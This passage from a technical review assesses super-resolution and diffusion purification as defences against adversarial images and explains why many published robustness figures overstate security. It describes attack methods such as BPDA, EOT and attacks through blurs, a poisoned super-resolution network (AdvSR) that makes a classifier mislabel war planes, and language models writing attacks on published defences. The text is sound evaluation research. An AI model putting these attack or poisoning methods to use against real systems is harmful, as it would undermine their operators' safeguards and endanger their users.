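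Mustafa and colleagues then tried BPDA and EOT, and report that a PGD attack with EOT at 8/255 lowered accuracy by "a mere 8.9%". Clean accuracy was 90.9%, so about 82% remained. Their single-step white-box FGSM attack lowers accuracy by 41.4 points at 5/255 and by 30.2 points at 2/255. Any image within 5/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so a PGD attacker could reuse the FGSM images. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack at 8/255 can therefore be no higher than 49.5%, and the reported drop was only 8.9 points because the PGD attack failed to find images that fool the model.

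It is unclear what went wrong. EOT has nothing to average over in a defence without randomness. If the attack averaged over other random changes, such as rotations, it solved a harder problem than necessary. If it replaced the entire defence with a crude approximation, it discarded the accurate gradients that EDSR provides.

The 2019 paper concludes that the defence works "equally well for black and white-box attacks", but the white-box table contradicts this. No later independent adaptive attack on this defence seems to have been published, so its true white-box accuracy is unknown. The published results show only that it is at most 28.7% at 16/255. An attacker who ran all these attacks and kept the best result for each image would probably lower this figure without any new method.

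### What happened to similar defences

Athalye and Carlini tested two defences from 2018 that closely resemble the two halves of this one, and reduced both to 0% accuracy on ImageNet photographs with a budget of only 4/255. They used BPDA to break pixel deflection, which supplied the wavelet denoiser. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) passes the image through a trained neural network and then to an ordinary classifier. Like EDSR, it is differentiable and has no randomness, so ordinary PGD through the whole system was enough to break it. The same attack could also force any chosen wrong label every time.

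HGD is the best guide to how super-resolution would perform against this attacker. HGD was even trained to remove adversarial perturbations, unlike EDSR. EDSR does enlarge the image, but the attacker can compute gradients through the enlargement too.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were presented at one 2018 conference and whose designers had claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table combines these results with later ones. The original figures come from each defence's designers, except the one for Mixup Inference, which Tramèr and colleagues quote for the designers' adaptive attack.

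| Defence | Images | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy after a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Quilting, variance minimisation | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 13% |
| Mixup Inference | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% |

By the time Mustafa and colleagues published, researchers had bypassed all four defences in their comparison. Outperforming those defences in a gray-box test was therefore no evidence of security.

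PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, the two explicit projections in the table, matter most for the manifold explanation. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack on the whole system because it would take too much computation and the system was too hard to differentiate. BPDA avoided the problem by not computing the projection's gradient.

Defense-GAN resisted attack better, but its remaining robustness came from errors in its projection. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that its generator could produce exactly, so a perfect projection would have left them unchanged. The changes required were only 1.46 times as large as those that fool an undefended classifier. These digits did not fool the real defence, because its inexact search for the closest generated image returned different ones.

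ME-Net shows how easily a careful evaluation can go wrong. It deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, on the assumption that photographs have a simple overall structure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared it with other preprocessing defences on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, scored 0%, variance minimisation 0.4% and PixelDefend 9%. ME-Net scored 40.8% after 1,000 attack steps with BPDA, and Yang and colleagues called it the first preprocessing method to remain effective.

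Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this attack did not average over the random deletions. On a faster version of ME-Net, BPDA alone left 35% accuracy, and averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced that to 15%. The same attack left 13% on the version that Yang and colleagues had featured. Most of the remaining accuracy came from the classifier, which was trained on reconstructed images and kept about 10% accuracy without any preprocessing.

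ME-Net was one of thirteen defences in that study. Almost all had been published with an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of every one. Against Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classification, their better attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the classifier scored without the defence. A white-box test by a defence's own designers, like the one in the 2019 super-resolution study, is therefore weak evidence until someone else has tried to break the defence.

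Attacks of this kind are also getting cheaper. Carlini and colleagues gave language models the code of published defences and asked them to write working attacks. The best model in early 2025 more than halved the accuracy of 11 out of 51 implementations. One was MagNet, the autoencoder defence from the first section, whose accuracy fell from 71.1% to 0.1%. The attacks cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, depending on the model. The models often failed to make a defence differentiable, but that is easier for super-resolution than for most of the others, and language models have improved a great deal since.

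### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues could not break the version they tested, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to about 8/255. Mustafa and colleagues added super-resolved copies of attacked images to the training set. Against white-box PGD at about 5/255, accuracy was 6.0% with ordinary training, 7.8% with their adversarial training and 10.2% with the extra images. *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) reports almost the same gain with a smaller classifier, from 8.2% to 10.4%.

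Both gains are over a very weak baseline. Mustafa and colleagues generated their training attacks with single-step FGSM, whereas the version that reached 47% used many-step PGD. Neither study tested whether adding super-resolved images to the stronger method helps.

Putting a purifier in front of a classifier that already has strong adversarial training can reduce its white-box accuracy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found this with denoising networks, including HGD, in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. The attacker exploits the denoiser as well as the classifier. In one test on CIFAR-10, denoising more than doubled the average distance between attacked images and the originals, from 7.51 to 18.68.

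Retraining the denoisers on attacks against the whole system helped but did not completely solve the problem. EDSR has had no such training, so anyone who adds it to a robust classifier should check that white-box accuracy does not fall.

### Keeping the defence secret

One reply, which Bhardwaj and colleagues at Arm rely on, is that a company can hide the defence inside a device. This has some merit, because many attackers run standard software against a public classifier, and the gray-box results show that super-resolution can stop many of these attacks.

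Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as trained weights or random choices. But they argue that a realistic test must at least let the attacker know the design and training method, and submit images to the system. A hidden chip does not prevent the attacker from submitting images, because anyone who buys the device can feed it pictures and observe the labels, which is all that some gradient-free attacks need. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail when the attacker has only this kind of access.

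Secrecy is especially unreliable here because the defence uses ready-made parts. An attacker who suspects super-resolution can download a few popular networks and compute a perturbation that works against all of them. Training a private network would help, but perhaps not much, because Choi and colleagues found that input changes computed against one super-resolution network often damage the output of another, although less severely.

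The MDI²FGSM result is the most direct evidence against relying on secrecy, because the attacker in that test knew nothing about super-resolution. Hiding the network is useful against careless attackers if the stakes are low, but an operator should not expect gray-box accuracy to hold once somebody has a reason to study the system.

### Small changes that ruin the super-resolved image

An attacker can target the super-resolution network itself. Choi and colleagues searched for small changes to the input that would change the enlarged picture as much as possible. They used 50 steps of I-FGSM and tested eight networks at a scale factor of 4. The loss was the distance between the network's outputs with and without the change, ‖M(x + ρ) − M(x)‖, and did not involve a classifier.

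At a budget of 8/255, the attacked inputs for EDSR looked the same as the originals, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 41.37 decibels on the Set5 pictures. The ratio for the outputs was 17.05 decibels, so the typical error grew about sixteenfold, from roughly 2 steps out of 255 to 36. Fingerprint-like patterns covered the enlarged pictures. Bicubic interpolation was far more robust.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that super-resolution moves altered images back towards clean ones. It may do so for perturbations computed without taking it into account, but it amplifies others. Choi and colleagues did not test whether the damaged images fooled a classifier, and the defence enlarges images by a factor of 2, not 4. Still, an attacker who wants a wrong label can use the same amplification.

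Larger networks tended to amplify perturbations more. On a set of 100 photographs, the output ratio, where lower values mean more amplification, was 16.14 decibels for EDSR, 19.19 for a version with 1.5 million parameters, and 26.66 for CARN-M, a network with 0.3 million. The training loss also mattered. ESRGAN scored 9.57 decibels, while a network with the same structure but no perceptual training scored 14.59. Networks that learn to add sharp texture apparently also add it to perturbations. Since tiny networks did as well as EDSR in the gray-box tests, a defender has little reason to choose a large one.

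The attacker can also control what appears in the enlarged picture. Choi and colleagues altered a small image of a scorecard so that ESRGAN turned the number 87 into 89, and all 20 people who looked at the result read it as 89. They also found single perturbations that damaged the output for many pictures, so an attacker does not always need to compute a new one for each image.

Simple countermeasures helped against attacks that did not account for them. Shrinking the attacked input by one pixel and stretching it back to its original size raised the ratio for EDSR from 16.14 to 25.01 decibels. The perturbations are fragile in the same way as gray-box perturbations, which are also easy to undo. However, an attacker who knew about the resizing could include it in the attack.

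### Super-resolution weights that cause errors

A defence built from downloaded parts also depends on whoever supplied them. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) trained super-resolution networks that make a classifier mislabel one kind of object, without any change to the input image. With their method, AdvSR, an attacker needs access to the network only before deployment, for example through a compromised download site.

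AdvSR minimises the sum of two losses:

classification loss with false labels + λ · image reconstruction loss.

The false labels mark every war plane as a tractor trailer, while all other classes keep their true labels. The reconstruction loss keeps the pictures close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between this loss and the classification loss. This training changes the super-resolution network but not the classifier.

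A five-class classifier labelled between 68% (for EDSR) and 82% of war planes as tractor trailers after the altered networks had processed the images, compared with 4% after normal networks. At least 97% of other objects kept their correct labels. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by 1.2 decibels for EDSR and rose slightly for SwinIR, a newer network, so the usual measures of image quality would give little sign of the alteration.

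The attack was much less precise with 20 classes. Only 14% to 26% of war planes were classified as tractor trailers, although 34% to 60% received some wrong label. Image quality also fell by roughly 3 to 6 decibels, with visible artefacts and colour distortion. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tested one classifier and one pair of classes, with 50 test images per class, and did not check whether further training on clean images would remove the effect. How serious the threat is for a classifier with 1,000 classes is therefore uncertain.

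Measuring accuracy separately for each class should expose an attack like this. In the five-class test, accuracy on war planes fell from 96% to between 18% and 32%. An overall average could hide the problem, because misclassifying every image in one of 1,000 classes lowers average accuracy by only 0.1 points. A defender can run clean images of every class through the downloaded network and through ordinary interpolation, and investigate any class with much lower accuracy under the network.

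## Combining super-resolution with diffusion and other purification steps

Super-resolution alone leaves part of the perturbation in the image, so several later defences combine it with other purification steps. They usually add a diffusion model, which removes more of the perturbation but takes much longer to run.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification drowns the perturbation in random noise and then removes the noise. Nie and colleagues introduced the standard version, DiffPure, in 2022. It first computes

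x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where x is the incoming image, z is an array of Gaussian noise, and a shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t rises from 0 to 1,000. A neural network then takes the noise out in small steps. The network learned this from photographs with noise added, so, like an ordinary super-resolution network, it has never seen an adversarial image.

The main setting is t. With the usual noise schedule, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 6 pixel levels out of 255 at t = 10, 39 at t = 90 and 66 at t = 150. A perturbation of 4 levels is easily hidden by the noise at t = 150, but not by the noise at t = 10.

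More noise also hides more of the photograph, and the network fills the gaps with plausible detail that may belong to a different object. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call the resulting mistakes purification error. They point out that DiffPure's theory shows that noise makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, but does not guarantee that the cleaned image keeps its original class. In tests by Park and colleagues, ResNet-50 labelled 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly without a defence, 74.5% after DiffPure at t = 10 and 67.8% at t = 150.

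### Super-resolution before diffusion

PuriFlow, the method that Park and colleagues propose, puts super-resolution in front of DiffPure:

1. Double the image's width and height with a super-resolution network.
2. Shrink the result back to the original size.
3. Add Gaussian noise up to time t.
4. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
5. Classify the result.

All the networks are ready-made. Repairing some of the damage before diffusion is meant to help, because a diffusion model that starts from a badly distorted image may denoise it in the wrong direction. The table shows the main test, which used ResNet-50, t = 10 and a gray-box attacker who ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255.

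| Defence | Clean | Attacked | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.0 | – |
| Super-resolution and shrinking | 73.7 | 30.7 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion | 74.5 | 38.4 | 1.08 |
| Both | 74.0 | 49.9 | 1.09 |

Super-resolution adds 11.5 points to diffusion for a hundredth of a second of extra computing. For DeiT-S, a transformer classifier, it adds 15.3 points.

The combined result can be explained without synergy, although Park and colleagues describe the combination as strongly synergistic. Of the images that ResNet-50 labelled correctly before the attack, super-resolution alone restores the correct label for about 40%, and diffusion alone for about 50%. If the two steps worked independently, together they would restore 70%, giving an accuracy of about 54%. The measured accuracy is slightly lower, at 49.9%, so the two steps restore more of the same images than independent steps would.

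Adding more noise has a similar effect. Raising t from 10 to 30 increases the combined method's accuracy from 49.9% to 61.4%, about the same gain as super-resolution gave at t = 10, and clean accuracy does not change. At t = 50 the combined method reaches 65.7%. But computing time grows in proportion to t, so super-resolution is best seen as a faster substitute for a longer diffusion process.

### Replacing super-resolution with a simpler step

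With a longer diffusion process, it hardly matters whether the first step is super-resolution. Park and colleagues set t to 90 and tried several alternatives for the first step under the same gray-box attack. MDSR is a relative of EDSR that handles several scale factors.

| Step before diffusion | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet denoising | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| Total variance minimisation | 57.8 | 57.0 |
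| Non-local means denoising | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| EDSR | 71.8 | 68.7 |
| ESRGAN | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| MDSR | 73.3 | 69.5 |

Replacing super-resolution with wavelet denoising lowers accuracy on attacked images by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Switching PuriFlow's shrinking method from bilinear to nearest-neighbour has a larger effect, lowering the ESRGAN version's accuracy from 68.8% to 66.6%. Super-resolution helps more clearly on clean images, where ESRGAN and MDSR score about two points higher than wavelets.

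The comparison has no row for diffusion alone at t = 90. Noise of 39 steps is far larger than a perturbation of 4, so diffusion may provide nearly all of the defence at this setting, and whatever is applied before it may help mainly by not damaging the picture. The results for the two weak denoisers fit this reading. They score badly because they damage the picture, and the attack then lowers their accuracy by less than two points.

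Park and colleagues attribute PuriFlow's gain to super-resolution restoring early VGG-19 features better than diffusion does. Raising t from 10 to 90 did not close that gap. At every layer they compared, super-resolution followed by diffusion at t = 90 came closer to the clean image than diffusion alone. This makes sense because noise erases fine texture and the diffusion model then invents new texture, whereas super-resolution works from the existing texture.

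It is less clear that the restored features cause the gain in accuracy. The published plot scales each layer separately, and Park and colleagues note that the actual distances in the very first layers are negligible. They also don't report feature distances for wavelet denoising, which protected the classifier almost as well. If wavelet denoising restored early features just as well, the explanation might still hold, but it wouldn't be specific to super-resolution. If it didn't, early features can't matter much at t = 90.

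### How the attack determines the score

A defence's measured robustness can vary widely with the attack used to test it. Park and colleagues also combined super-resolution with one-shot denoising, in which the diffusion model predicts the clean image in a single step and an optimiser refines the result over a few rounds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this version scored 91.0% under BPDA with EOT but 60.8% under PGD with EOT.

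BPDA is meant for defences without a usable gradient, but a diffusion model is a neural network and does have one. Computing that gradient takes a lot of memory and computation because it has to pass through every denoising step. DiffPure's evaluation saved memory by approximating the gradient with the adjoint method. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Lee and Kim found in 2023 that this method can overstate accuracy. Lee and Kim instead compute gradients using fewer, longer denoising steps, and combine this with PGD and EOT.

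The table shows CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for the WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The rows for DiffPure, NADD and adversarial training come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others come from Park and colleagues. The AutoAttack figure for PuriFlow comes from their supplement.

| Defence | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 63.1 | 46.8 |
| NADD | 85.2 | 71.1 | 59.5 |
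| One-shot denoising | 88.1 | – | 59.4 |
| Super-resolution, one-shot denoising | 91.0 | – | 60.8 |
| PuriFlow with DiffPure | 83.0 | 87.1 | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 63.4 | 66.0 |

DiffPure's accuracy falls 35 points from the weakest attack to the strongest. Under PGD with EOT, the adversarially trained classifier beats every purifier in the table. But it labels 87.5% of clean images correctly, while the purifiers label 90% or more.

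Super-resolution raises the score of one-shot denoising by 2.9 points under BPDA and 1.4 under PGD. The adaptive tests used 512 images, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The AutoAttack score for PuriFlow with DiffPure should have prompted further checks. The combination's clean accuracy is 90.1%, and AutoAttack lowered it by only three points, whereas the cruder BPDA attack lowered it by seven. Park and colleagues followed DiffPure's procedure for AutoAttack, so an inaccurate gradient is a likely cause. DiffAttack, which other researchers designed for diffusion purifiers, lowers accuracy much more. With the larger classifier WideResNet-70-16, PuriFlow scores 86.9% under AutoAttack and 59.5% under DiffAttack.

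On ImageNet with ResNet-50, PuriFlow scores 52.9% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 40.9% for DiffPure, and 43.8% under DiffAttack, compared with 28.1%. These gains of 12 to 16 points are far larger than those for one-shot denoising. Super-resolution may repair damage that diffusion cannot, or the additional network may make an already difficult gradient harder to compute, so that the attack finds fewer of the adversarial images that exist. PGD with EOT and accurate gradients would help to decide between these explanations, but Park and colleagues report that attack only for the one-shot version. Without that test, 43.8% is a better guide than 52.9% to PuriFlow's security on ImageNet, though it is still an upper bound.

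### Blurring the image and rebuilding it

Dai and colleagues deliberately blur an image, then restore it with super-resolution. On ImageNet, the blur replaces each pixel with the average of the other 14 pixels in a surrounding block three pixels high and five wide. ResShift, a diffusion-based super-resolution network, then rebuilds the detail, and the defence resizes the output for the classifier.

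They choose a diffusion model because ordinary super-resolution networks modify the pixels they receive and so carry features of the input, including the perturbation, through to the output. ResShift instead uses the blurred image to guide its denoising. This only partly separates the output from the input, because the blurred image still contains any perturbation that survived the blur. ResShift suits this task well because it was trained on images that had been blurred and had noise added.

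The defence works well against an attacker who ignores it. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, ResNet-50 with the defence scores 67.6%, and super-resolution contributes about 12 points of that. Its clean accuracy is 75.3%, close to its accuracy with no defence. When the blur and super-resolution are both added before DiffPure, the blur matters more. DiffPure scores 43.9% alone, 65.3% after the blur, and 69.4% after both steps. With MimicDiffusion, another diffusion purifier, super-resolution adds less than one point to the blur.

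The method is also faster, taking 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image on the team's hardware, compared with 13.3 for DiffPure and 146.1 for MimicDiffusion. Using 4 steps instead of 15 cuts the time to 0.4 seconds but also lowers accuracy to 65.3%.

Dai and colleagues also retrained ResShift to undo their own blur, using attacked images as examples of what the output should not resemble. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 82.0% to 85.6%. On ImageNet, which ResShift had already been trained on, the gain was only 1.2 points.

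The comparison with adversarial training needs care because at least one of two published tables must have the wrong perturbation budget. Dai and colleagues report accuracies of 31.06%, 26.95%, 37.89% and 35.51% for four adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers at ε = 8/255. Park and colleagues report the same four numbers for the same classifiers at ε = 4/255.

The larger problem is that the adaptive attacks did not differentiate through the blur. The code implements the blur with operations that block gradients, and Dai and colleagues restricted the attacker's gradients to the diffusion model. They present the blocked gradient as a strength, but by the standards of the previous section it is gradient masking. It is also easy to get around, because a blur is a weighted average that an attacker can rewrite in one line of differentiable code.

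Leaving the blur out of an attack greatly changes the kind of perturbation it finds. Suppose the attack adds a fine checkerboard of +8 and −8. Each average in the blur includes six neighbours with the same sign as the centre pixel and eight with the opposite sign, so the blur reduces the pattern to about 1 step. A smooth patch of +8 passes through almost unchanged. An attacker who includes the blur would therefore favour smooth patterns instead of wasting much of the budget on fine ones.

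The published scores are what one would expect from an attack with this weakness. On CIFAR-10, the defence scores 82.0% under AutoAttack, 81.2% under BPDA and 80.9% under PGD with EOT, although the same three attacks give very different results for DiffPure. The likelier explanation for the similar scores is that none of the attacks accounted properly for the blur. Dai and colleagues instead conclude that the defence works about equally well against standard and adaptive attacks.

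They report two limits. Purified images can be lower in quality than those from earlier methods, so they recommend using them mainly to detect attacks, a much more modest use than classification. The defence also does worse against unrestricted attacks, in which a generative model creates a misleading picture from scratch, so there is no small perturbation to remove. Against AdvDiff, one such attack on ImageNet, it scores 42.2%, compared with 25% to 27% for the other diffusion purifiers tested.

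### Training the purifier on attacked images

All the networks so far learned from ordinary photographs with ordinary damage. *DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) instead trains a purifier on 50,000 pairs of images, each a clean picture and a version attacked with PGD. The loss is the average absolute difference between the purifier's output and the clean picture, so this training, unlike EDSR's, directly rewards removing the perturbation.

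The first half of DISCO closely resembles a small EDSR, with 15 residual blocks and 64 feature maps. The second half is a small network that computes one output pixel at a time from the features in the surrounding three-by-three area. It can compute a colour for any position, including between the original pixels, so the output can be any size. Ho and Vasconcelos argue that a purifier needs to model only small patches of natural images, because a faint attack cannot change the overall scene. Small patches are easier to learn than whole pictures, and DISCO has only 1.6 million parameters.

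Against a gray-box attacker, DISCO scores 85.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 50.7% for JPEG compression, and its clean accuracy is 89.3%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 it scores 68.2%. DISCO also transfers to other datasets. A version trained only on ImageNet images attacked with FGSM scored 74.3% on CIFAR-10.

Training on attacks helps less when the attacker knows the defence. Under the BPDA attack on CIFAR-10, one DISCO network in front of a VGG16 classifier gives about 47% accuracy, and five in sequence give 57.8%. The earlier purification methods in the same comparison give less than 1%.

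Ho and Vasconcelos argue that attacking a chain of networks takes a lot of computation, because the attacker needs gradients through every stage while the defender trains only one. But the extra computation is modest, since five stages have 8 million parameters in total, fewer than many classifiers.

BPDA is also an odd attack to use on a network with exact gradients. Ordinary PGD through the whole system broke HGD, a similar denoiser. DISCO needs the same test before its 57.8% can count as white-box accuracy.

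Another proposal is to vary the number of stages at random for each image. An attack computed for two stages left accuracy at 52% when the defence used two stages, 55.3% when it used one and 59.8% when it used three. Guessing the wrong number therefore weakens the attack by only three to eight percentage points, and the attacker could average gradients over the possible numbers of stages.

### Using super-resolution to find adversarial patches

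An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern that covers part of an image, such as a printed sticker on a road sign. Inside the patch the attacker may change pixels by any amount. Super-resolution doesn't remove such a patch, and may even sharpen it. Khalili, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SuperPure*, therefore use a super-resolution network to locate the patch:

1. Shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height.
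2. Enlarge it back to full size with Real-ESRGAN, a successor to ESRGAN.
3. Compare the result with the input pixel by pixel, and black out every pixel whose difference exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat until a pass blacks out almost no new pixels.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related, so the network can rebuild most of the picture from the small copy. Pixels in an adversarial patch are much less predictable, and the team measured a squared error about seven times as large inside patches as outside. The method therefore uses what the network has learned about natural images, but doesn't need the network to restore the right content. The published algorithm multiplies the image by the mask of suspicious pixels, which would keep the patch and delete everything else, so an implementation has to invert the mask.

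A patch of 64 by 64 pixels reduced ResNet-152's accuracy to 4.4%. SuperPure raised accuracy to 66.2%, while PatchCleanser, an established defence that masks one region at a time, raised it to 33.8%. SuperPure took about half a second per image, compared with 37 seconds for PatchCleanser.

Masking gives 0% accuracy against DorPatch, an attack that scatters weaker changes over many small areas, because each change stays below the threshold. A version called SuperPure+ scored 59%. It finishes by doubling the image's size with Real-ESRGAN and shrinking it back, much like the first two steps of PuriFlow. So super-resolution does help as a purifier when the changes are scattered and low-contrast.

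SuperPure+ also appears to improve accuracy on clean images, raising ResNet-152's from 71.7% to 79.9%. A similar step lowered clean accuracy in the tests by Park and colleagues. The results probably differ because the images in the SuperPure+ study had already lost detail, some of which super-resolution restored. EfficientNet-B0, another classifier in the study, scored only 60.8% on them without a defence, though it normally labels about 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The same restoration may account for part of the accuracy on attacked images.

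In a white-box test with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, SuperPure kept 51.5% accuracy, while plain shrinking and enlarging kept 4.9%. Khalili and colleagues attribute part of this resistance to operations that do not preserve gradients predictably. The threshold is one such operation, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the mask unchanged. An attack that replaced the threshold with a smooth approximation might do considerably better, so the 51.5%, like the other white-box scores, may overstate the defence's robustness.

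### Purification in 2026

Recent work has concentrated on diffusion. NADD, the January 2026 method of Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure and then steers the denoising back towards the input. It picks a target x + u, where x is the incoming image and u is a random change whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum. Each denoising step then becomes

(1 − w) · (the model's step) + w · (a step towards the target).

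The weight w shrinks as the noise decreases, and reaches zero before denoising ends. On CIFAR-10, the best setting added noise with a standard deviation at least eight times the full range of pixel values. That leaves almost nothing of the picture, so most of the information about it must come from the steering.

Steering towards an attacked image can also make the model rebuild the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues kept steering to the end, this reduced accuracy under attack to almost zero.

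On ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, NADD scores 44.2%, with a clean accuracy of 76.2%. Its designers call this a record, ahead of 42.2% for a purifier by Lee and Kim and 39.1% for the best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison, but they leave out PuriFlow's 52.9%. The NADD and PuriFlow scores may not be comparable, because NADD needs few enough steps for the attack to use full gradients, which makes its test more demanding. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 for Lee and Kim's purifier. Nguyen and colleagues say their method still needs testing against attacks designed for its steering and noise.

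*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, from November 2026, tests diffusion purifiers outside image classification, in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text and can choose actions on a web page. Many purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels to suit the diffusion model. On questions about text in photographs, this lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points. Running nearly the same purifier on overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points.

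The same study found that the way a system combines random runs is part of the defence. With one purifier, averaging the scores of four runs lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points, while a majority vote over twenty runs lowered it by 4.0. The idea of voting came from DiffBreak, a re-evaluation of diffusion purification that uses the majority label over several purified copies of an image. A score from a single random run may therefore misrepresent a system that uses many, on both clean and attacked images.

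Diffusion purifiers clearly outperformed simpler processing in a simulated web shop. The attacker changed pixel values in one product photograph by up to 64 out of 255, using perturbations built to survive compression and resizing, but did not know about the defence. Accuracy was 85.0% with the fast diffusion purifier. It was 40.0% with the best of JPEG compression, added noise and coarser colours, using only settings that harmed clean images no more than the purifier did. Estimating the attack's location or strength gave no improvement over using a fixed amount of noise.

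These are gray-box results, and attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* cites a related experiment in which JPEG compression cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker optimised through the compression.

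## Analysing the projection mathematically

The experiments do not settle whether super-resolution acts as a projection onto natural images. Geometry can show how much protection an exact projection would give, and whether a good super-resolution network must behave like one. Park and colleagues published a proof that it must, but one step does not follow from the others.

### Nearest points, tangents and reach

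Let K be the set of natural images, seen as points in the space of all arrays of n pixel values. The nearest-point projection π sends any image p to the member of K closest to it:

π(p) = the point q in K with the smallest ‖p − q‖.

From here on, the double bars mean ℓ2 length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A natural image is its own nearest point, so π leaves it unchanged, and applying π twice gives the same result as applying it once. This last property, idempotence, is easy to satisfy, since even a program that returns the same photograph for every input has it.

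Any small change to a natural image x is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. The tangent part leads along K to a slightly different natural image, such as a slightly brighter one. The normal part is perpendicular to all tangent directions and leads away from K. If K has dimension k, there are k independent tangent directions, which span the tangent space, and n − k independent normal directions. The matrix P keeps the tangent part of a change and removes the normal part.

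Some points have more than one nearest point in K. If K is a circle, for instance, its centre is equally far from every point on it. The reach of K, which *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) credits to the mathematician Herbert Federer, is the distance from K to the closest points with this property. A circle's reach is its radius, a flat plane's is infinite, and two parallel planes a distance d apart have a reach of d/2. The reach is therefore small if K bends sharply or if two parts of it, such as two classes, come close together.

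Nobody knows the reach of the natural image manifold K, but a simple case suggests that it is not large. In pictures of a single sharp edge between black and white, 224 pixels tall, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes one column completely, a distance of √(224 × 3), or about 26. The next one-pixel move changes a different column, so it is in a perpendicular direction. This family of pictures therefore turns through a right angle about every 26 units, so its radius of curvature is about 17 or less somewhere along the way, and its reach can be no larger than that. Real photographs can vary in many other ways, which might make K flatter.

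### How far a projection can land from the original

Suppose x is a natural image and an attacker turns it into x + ρ. Then

‖π(x + ρ) − x‖ ≤ ‖π(x + ρ) − (x + ρ)‖ + ‖ρ‖ ≤ ‖ρ‖ + ‖ρ‖ = 2‖ρ‖.

The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because π picks the closest natural image to x + ρ, and x is a natural image at distance ‖ρ‖. The bound holds whatever the shape of K, and it cannot be improved without an assumption about that shape. If K were just two points and ρ moved x slightly past their midpoint, the projection would be the other point, almost 2‖ρ‖ from x.

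The projection is better behaved inside the reach. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) restates Federer's result that if two points lie within a distance h < r of a manifold of reach r, their projections are at most r/(r − h) times as far apart as the points. This factor is about 1.5 for r = 17 and h = 6, and close to 1 for much smaller perturbations.

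These bounds imply that if the classifier assigns the right label to x and to every natural image within 2‖ρ‖ of it, then projecting and classifying x + ρ also gives the right label, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. An undefended classifier would need to assign the right label to every image within half that radius, whether natural or not. An exact projection therefore helps by ensuring that the classifier receives only natural images. The bound does not guarantee that projection brings the image closer to the original.

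A real defence is only approximately a projection, so its output may lie off K. If the output can land up to e away from x in any direction, the classifier has to be constant within a radius larger than e around x, including on unnatural images. This is hard to achieve because ordinary classifiers are so fragile on those images. Zhang and colleagues fooled Inception v3 with changes of average length 0.28.

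### A flat example with 150,528 dimensions

If K is flat, the projection is easy to compute, because π(x + ρ) = x + Pρ. As an example, we assume that K is flat and 40-dimensional and that the image is a 224 by 224 colour image, so n = 150,528.

Random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by 4/255 has length (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.09. The projection keeps only the part along the 40 tangent directions. That part has a typical length of (4/255) × √40, or about 0.10, which is less than 2% of the original length. It depends only on the size of the change per pixel and the dimension of K, not on the number of pixels.

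The projection does not remove a perturbation along K. If brightening the whole picture is a tangent direction, adding 4/255 to every pixel value also gives a change of length 6.09, and the projection keeps all of it. This change is unlikely to fool a classifier, but an attacker can look for a tangent direction that the classifier does respond to. The perturbation that survives can be about 60 times as long as what remains of random noise.

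In the toy classifier from the first section, an attack with ε = 2 lowered the score for a cat from +10 to about −20. If an exact projection is applied first, and the weights have no special relation to K, the same attack lowers the score by only about 0.008. An attacker who knows the projection can do better by following the tangent part of the weights, but can still lower the score by no more than about 0.5. An exact projection would therefore protect this classifier even in a white-box test.

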